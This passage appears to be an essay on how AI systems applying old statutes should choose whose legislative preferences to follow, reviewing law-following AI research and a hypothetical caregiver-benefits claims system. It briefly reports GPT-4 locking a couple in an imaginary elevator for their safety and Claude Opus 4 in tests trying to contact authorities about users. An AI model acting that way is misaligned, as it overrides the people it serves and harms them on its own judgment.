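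### Building AI systems around the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose that AI agents, which carry out tasks on someone's behalf, should refuse to break the law even when that person orders them to. They worry most about government, where AI agents might one day investigate people, give orders to police or decide who is eligible for benefits. AI agents lack the fear of prison or lawsuits that may keep officials from breaking the law.

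They would rather have AI systems obey the law than a set of values chosen by AI companies, because the law has more legitimacy. They argue in part that a new federal law usually reflects wide agreement, since it has to win approval from several bodies that answer to different voters. This is a good argument for obeying statutes Congress has passed. It gives much less support to a rule that today's Congress would probably pass but hasn't, or to a rule that the Congress of 1970 would have passed if it had thought about ponds.

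O'Keefe et al. consider two options for an AI agent when the law is unclear. The agent could rely on its own legal judgment, but it might reach very unorthodox conclusions and unsettle the legal order by acting on them. Or it could predict how a court would rule, which would tie its decisions to a human institution with the authority to settle disputes. O'Keefe et al. find prediction more appealing but leave the matter open. Their questions for future research include which laws an agent must obey and how rigorously, but not which legislature's preferences should fill a gap in a statute.

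In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) wants AI systems to use statutes, court decisions and legal reasoning to learn what people value and how to carry out incomplete instructions. He leans toward the present. He prefers law to ethical theory partly because legislatures keep revising the law, so a system that keeps up with it also keeps up with society. He suggests that newer statutes offer "fresher pulse checks on citizen attitudes", but he leaves open how much weight a system should give to each law.

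An AI system that learned from recent environmental laws that Americans dislike pollution would still not know whether the Lakes Act covers seepage, even though a newer statute may well be better evidence of what citizens value. Public attitudes can also differ from what Congress could enact.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo 2025) compares AI models to judges and asks how much the past should bind the present. In its deliberately simple picture of judging, a judge begins with rules and precedents and, if they support several answers, chooses among them by considering justice, policy or principle. Similarly, a model draws on patterns in its training data, and its developers then train it to respect principles such as fairness. Caputo relies heavily on Dworkin and Sunstein, two of the scholars whom Elhauge groups with Eskridge. Elhauge would object that this picture leaves out a step,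 because a judge with several plausible readings should ask what a legislature would want before asking what is just.

The question of interpretive method came up in August 2025, when more than forty scholars met in Cambridge, England, to discuss law-following AI. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a system should be a textualist or a purposivist, and argue that someone has to decide this explicitly. That decision would not be enough, because, as Strauss pointed out, a textualist or a purposivist can look either to the time of enactment or to the present. A developer who chose purposivism would still have to decide whose purposes count.

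### Which version of the law?

An AI system can also make the simpler mistake of applying a version of the statute that is no longer in force. Its training documents were written over many years and may include the statute's old wording as well as its current wording.

*NitiBench+* (2026), a study of how AI systems answer questions about Thai law, reviewed 53 standard tests of legal ability. Forty-four cite statutes in their reference answers, but only nine record which version they mean, and none grades a system on using the right one. An earlier test by the same researchers was based on the statutes of 2024. Two years later, 2.3 percent of its citations were out of date, including one to the minimum age for marriage, which Thailand's marriage equality law had changed.

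A high score on such a test therefore doesn't show that a system knows current law. Applying repealed wording is a mistake on any theory of interpretation, since Elhauge, Eskridge and D'Amato would all apply an amendment that the legislature actually passed. An agency can reduce the risk by giving the system the current text with each claim, but that won't help when the text is unclear.

### Five models and 56 rules

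Different models may interpret the same text differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 56 rules from the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic published in 2023 to guide its model Claude. They reworded each rule as a command, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Then they showed five freely available models from Alibaba, Meta and Google real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked each model whether the chatbot's reply obeyed the rule.

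For 20 of the 56 rules, the five models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they failed to agree more than 85 percent of the time.

This measure is strict because one differing answer among the five models breaks a consensus. If each model independently departed from the usual answer 13 percent of the time, all five would give that answer in only half of the conversations (0.87^5 ≈ 0.50), so the models may have agreed with one another more often than the result suggests. The rules are also vaguer than most statutes, and developers have since released much stronger models. Stronger models should make fewer careless mistakes, but careful readers can also disagree about a vague rule, as the Supreme Court justices did about Title VII in *Bostock*.

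When He and colleagues gave no instructions about how to interpret the rules, all five models tended to read them broadly, more like purposivists than textualists, although this varied from rule to rule. A broad reading can go badly wrong. In one example, GPT-4 operated an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple who seemed not to know about a lockdown during a virus outbreak asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety and released them only later. A system that read a benefits statute this broadly might be generous to claimants, but might also be overzealous about fraud.

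He and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to tell every model to use the same method of interpretation, chosen from twelve that they based on legal theories and canons. They tested it on the five rules that had divided the models most and measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all five models agree and about 0.97 when they split three to two. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no method to follow. Many methods reduced it for a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

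The second remedy was to rewrite the rule. For this test, He and colleagues had one model judge each conversation twelve times, using a different method each time, while another model searched for wording that would make the answers agree. Average disagreement about the rule on threats to humanity fell from 0.413 to 0.033 once the rule required a response to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Disagreement about the other four rules in the test also fell sharply.

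Seven people compared the reworded rules that He and colleagues selected with the originals, and most saw no substantial change in meaning. But one rewording replaced a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture with a duty not to "promote or condone" it. A reply that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule but might break the old one. The judgments may have become more consistent partly because the new rule required less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments don't necessarily follow what the rule's author intended.

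An agency could easily use the first remedy when it applies an old statute. The second would require Congress to amend the statute, or an agency to issue a rule if Congress has given it that power. Either remedy could make a system consistently apply the wrong legislature's preferences. If a developer told every model to follow the enacting legislature, the models would probably agree more often, but that wouldn't show that the enacting legislature was the right one.

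In *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI*, Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such methods to extend Eskridge's theory and Ferejohn and Weingast's model of strategic judges. One useful experiment would be to give several models an unclear statute, add a later agency rule or related law, see whether their readings change, and then repeat the test with a clear statute. A model that followed Elhauge's rule would change only its reading of the unclear one. The experiment would show how the models interpret statutes, but not why real justices vote as they do.

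### Is a persuasive answer an interpretation?

Some lawyers and judges already use AI models to interpret legal texts. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has asked several models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argue that models can help courts interpret contracts. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, has given Claude entire case files and asked it to write the court's opinion. These four disagree about how much of a judge's work to give to models, but they all think models are useful. Models have learned from enormous amounts of ordinary writing and are cheap to consult.

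Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that models are not yet ready for this work. They re-examined their opponents' examples and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the wording of a question could change the answer, often enough to change who would win the case. They call this the reliability gap. They also describe an epistemic gap, meaning that even a perfectly consistent answer might measure the wrong thing, just as a carefully designed survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would not reveal the temperature of the sun.

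Much of their argument concerns the difference between a judge's reasoning and the opinion she writes. People accept a judicial decision largely because the judge is supposed to have reasoned from the legal sources to a conclusion. A model can write a convincing opinion without having done that, so a well-written opinion is weak evidence that its conclusion is sound.

Supporters of these tools can reply that human judges are inconsistent too, and that a claimant may do better with a good model than with an official who has ten minutes for each file. Grimmelman and colleagues accept that people vary, but they think human interpretation is a different kind of activity. Their first objection looks easier to overcome than their second, because researchers can measure reliability and newer models may improve it. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored almost twenty percentage points higher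 than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a leading test of legal ability, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A-plus grades on law school exams in 2025. But better scores alone can't show that a model's answer is the kind of thing that should settle a legal dispute.

The epistemic gap is especially wide for old statutes. Supporters value models partly because the models have learned from so much present-day writing. But a model that relied on that writing might read "organic waste" in the Lakes Act in its newer sense of food scraps. A careful user could ask about usage in 1970, but she would still need an old dictionary to check the answer.

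### Can a model estimate a legislature's preferences?

Elhauge's argument depends on how accurately an interpreter can estimate what each legislature would enact, and AI might improve these estimates. Nay notes that bill passage in Congress is predictable to some extent, and he published a model for predicting it in 2017. But such predictions start with an actual bill, while Elhauge's judge usually has to consider a point that no bill addresses. High accuracy can also be misleading, because if only four bills in a hundred pass, a program that always predicts failure will be right 96 percent of the time.

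Researchers also ask models to answer questions as members of a particular group would, a method called *silicon sampling*. According to the workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, the answers reflect most groups' views imperfectly but can match them remarkably well. Even if a model answered correctly for all 535 members of Congress, its answers would not establish an enactable preference, because the outcome also depends on committees, vetoes and what else is in the bill. In the earlier example of a House split into three groups, someone who knew every member's preferences would still need to know who controlled the order of the votes to predict the outcome.

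A model trained on recent writing has information about what happened after a statute passed, and this hindsight may influence its account of what the enacting legislature wanted. Developers could train a model only on texts from before the vote, but it would still learn a great deal from speeches, and as Rodriguez and Weingast point out, a bill's strongest supporters tend to exaggerate how much it will do.

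These estimates are also hard to check. Researchers can test predictions about courts against later decisions, and they can occasionally test a prediction about today's Congress if it takes up the question, but they can never test a prediction of what the Congress of 1970 would have done about seepage. So a system could steadily improve at predicting courts while its estimates of the enactors' wishes became more fluent but no more accurate.

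Estimates of current preferences are easier to manipulate. If a system used news coverage and online comments to estimate what Congress would pass, an industry could try to change its decisions by flooding the internet with both. Elhauge's requirement of official action offers some protection, because getting a statute passed is much harder than posting a million comments.

### A claim under the Caregivers Act

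Suppose Congress passed a Caregivers Act in 1974 that pays $400 a month to anyone who "gives up work" to care for a disabled relative. Ruth, a bookkeeper, has cut her hours from forty a week to fifteen to look after her disabled father. The rest of the Act doesn't show whether she has given up work, and no court or senior official has decided the point. An AI system handles claims for the agency that runs the program.

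The Act's sponsors in 1974 wanted to help people like Ruth. But they needed the votes of members who worried about the cost and would have accepted payments only for people who left their jobs entirely. Today a bill to cover reduced hours would pass both chambers, and the president would sign it. In 2021 Congress created a tax credit for caregivers that covers people who cut their hours. The two legislatures know the same facts about part-time work but disagree about whether to spend the money.

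The table compares four policies that the agency could give its system.

| Policy | Ruth's claim | What the system would rely on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the enacting legislature | Probably denied | Records of the bargaining in 1974 | Nobody can check the estimate |
| Follow current enactable preferences | Granted, if the tax credit is good enough evidence | Official action since 1974 | Related laws may not settle this point |
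| Predict the courts | Probably denied | Court decisions and judges' methods | Predictions may reflect judges' politics |
| Ask an authorized person | Depends on the official | A ruling from that official | Delay, and the president's influence |

An AI system has one clear advantage over a claims officer in following the enacting legislature, which is that it has time to read every hearing and committee report on the Act. But a thorough search may turn up support for both sides, and the system would still have to decide which members' votes the bill needed and which of their statements were credible.

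Under the second policy, the system must decide whether the tax credit reliably shows what Congress would do about the monthly payments. The credit shows that Congress was willing to help people who reduce their hours. But Congress may have chosen a tax credit because it did not want to expand the payments, or may have passed it as one item in a much larger bill. If the evidence isn't good enough, the system follows the enactors' preferences under Elhauge's rule, and Ruth loses. The same would happen if Congress were inside its gridlock interval on the subject and had passed no relevant law since 1974.

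The third policy effectively lets judges choose which legislature the system follows. For now, it would probably lead to the same result as the first, because after *Loper Bright* a court would look for the meaning that the Act had when it passed. If the Supreme Court returned to something like *Chevron*, the system might have to change its answer even though neither the Act nor anyone's view of caregivers had changed.

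O'Keefe et al. compare such a prediction to the one federal judges make when they apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled. The judges estimate how the state's highest court would rule, but it would be improper for them to consider that one of its members is easily bribed. For the same reason, O'Keefe et al. would not let an AI agent assume that it could intimidate a judge, hide evidence or obtain a pardon.

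Judges' politics are a harder problem. A system trained to predict outcomes may learn that judges in one region are more sympathetic to claimants. It might then grant Ruth's claim there and deny an identical claim elsewhere. If the appeals courts in the two regions have adopted different readings, the agency may have to accept this unequal treatment. The treatment is much harder to defend when it rests only on a prediction from the judges' past votes.

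Prediction is also less useful when a question is unlikely to reach a court. O'Keefe et al. point out that many rules that bind the executive branch never reach one. Ruth can appeal if the agency denies her claim, but people who receive payments they aren't owed are unlikely to complain. Courts may therefore have few chances to correct a reading that is too generous.

Under the fourth policy, the system would refer the question to an official with power over the program, such as the head of the agency. It would then apply her ruling to Ruth and everyone in the same position. The official would still need a theory of interpretation to choose between the legislatures, but Congress can question her and a court can review her ruling.

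### Is an AI system like a court or an agency?

Elhauge would have courts wait for official action but let agency officials judge the political mood for themselves. The system in Ruth's case works for an agency, so one might think it should have the same freedom.

But agencies have this freedom because their leaders are exposed to political pressure. An AI system does not lose its job or its budget when it misjudges Congress. Its managers might, but only if someone notices the mistake. If the system decided 200,000 claims a year, politicians could not keep track of the decisions, just as they could not keep track of the customs rulings in *Mead*.

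The system is not much like a court, either. Its reading of the Act binds no one outside the program. It decides without arguments from both sides, and nobody will publish its reasons unless the agency arranges it. Its decision is still final for any claimant who does not appeal.

An AI system's position is closest to that of a claims officer who is also a very good researcher. When it decides a claim, it should be at least as restrained as Elhauge's judge and rely only on official acts, not on its own impression of politics. When it helps the head of the agency prepare a ruling, it can look more widely. It could summarize the debates of 1974, collect recent bills and hearings, and estimate the cost of covering reduced hours. The agency head could then propose a rule and invite public comment. Congress could object before the rule took effect, and a court could still reject it afterward.

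Garrett's criticism that agencies follow the president more than Congress applies to this arrangement too. O'Keefe et al. raise the related difficulty that a law requiring the government's AI systems to refuse unlawful orders might conflict with the president's power to issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch.

A partial answer is to let the official choose only among plausible readings. She could tell the system whether reduced hours count as giving up work, but not to reject every claim from states that voted against the president. The system would still have to judge which readings are plausible, and lawyers often disagree about that, as they do over the Comstock Act. But this limit would prevent the worst abuses without requiring the system to settle every hard question.

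Suppose instead that the paper mill, a private company, uses an AI system to run its pumps. The system has no authority to update the Lakes Act, and there may be no official who can give it a binding answer. It is in much the same position as the mill's lawyer, who would predict what a court is likely to decide and explain the risk to the managers. It should not assume that seepage is legal just because the Congress of 1970 would have allowed it, or shut down the pond just because today's Congress would ban it.

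### One mistake, 200,000 times

If 200,000 people in Ruth's position apply, having one system decide all their claims matters a great deal. Suppose denial has a 60 percent chance of being the correct reading, meaning the one the Supreme Court would eventually adopt. Human officers might disagree, denying 60 percent of the claims and granting 40 percent. They would make 80,000 mistakes if denial is correct and 120,000 if it is not, for an expected total of 96,000. A system that denied every claim would make no mistakes if denial is correct and 200,000 if it is not, for an expected total of 80,000.

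So the system would make fewer mistakes on average, and it would treat similar people alike. But there is a 40 percent chance that it would be wrong about everyone. The human officers' mistakes would also be easier to notice, since two neighbors with the same facts might receive different answers and ask why.

These numbers are one reason the system should ask before it decides. If the head of the agency held hearings and her ruling had a 75 percent chance of being correct, the expected number of mistakes would fall from 80,000 to 50,000. Hearings would be far too expensive for a single claim, but their cost is small when spread across 200,000. The main disadvantage is delay, though the agency could make temporary payments in the meantime if the law allowed it.

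O'Keefe et al. worry about a similar concentration of power in the courts. If every AI system had to obey the latest ruling, a single trial judge could change how all of them behave, and people would have more reason to pressure that judge. They suggest that a panel of judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. An AI company could have a similar effect without any ruling, because a new version of its model might read "gives up work" differently. An agency could guard against this by writing down the reading it has adopted and testing each new version against it.

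The system's own decisions could also distort later evidence about what Congress wants. If it denies claims like Ruth's for ten years, a court may treat the denials as the agency's settled practice. A lawyer might add that Congress has amended the Act twice without objecting, as in *North Haven*. But perhaps no official ever considered the question and nobody in Congress knew about the denials. Brudney complained that judges rely on legal trends that other judges created, and here the trend might come from a model's first guess. Courts should therefore give weight to a practice only if a responsible official adopted it openly.

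An AI system may also enforce a statute more thoroughly than the enacting legislature expected. Suppose the Caregivers Act requires recipients to report any gift worth more than $25. In 1974 officials had no practical way to check, and Congress assumed they would pursue only serious cases. An AI system with access to bank records could find every birthday present above that amount. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a similar concern about European privacy law, where automatic monitoring could lead to strict enforcement of rules that officials rarely enforced, even if legislators never wanted that. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that laws written for people may be inadequate when an AI system's speed or scale makes a normally harmless act harmful.

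The $25 limit is clear, so neither default rule would let the system change it. The agency may still have some choice about which violations to pursue. If the system pursued all of them, it would apply the enactors' words exactly but produce a program they probably wouldn't have voted for. An official should also decide which ones to pursue before the system starts checking bank accounts.

### Rules that AI companies write

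The documents that AI companies write for their models raise a smaller version of the same problem. Anthropic has reported that, in tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities when a user seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. Nadeem and colleagues suggest that this may be due to a rule in the 2023 constitution to prefer responses that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". He and colleagues caution that it is difficult to show that the rule caused the behavior. But the example raises the question of whether a model should follow what a rule's writers expected at the time or what the company wants now.

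The case for following present wishes is stronger for a company's rules for its model than for statutes. The company can usually revise a rule quickly, without the consent of a second chamber or a president. There may also be no losing side whose compromise the model needs to protect. But users have some claim to rely on what the company has published, much as D'Amato's client relies on a statute. He and colleagues note that a model usually has nothing like a legislative history to consult when such a rule is unclear.

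OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec, describing how its models should behave. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. cite its rule that the models must comply with applicable laws, but such a rule doesn't settle how to read an unclear old law. When a user's own instruction is old and no longer seems to fit what the user wants, a model can often ask the user, which no judge can do with the Congress of 1970.
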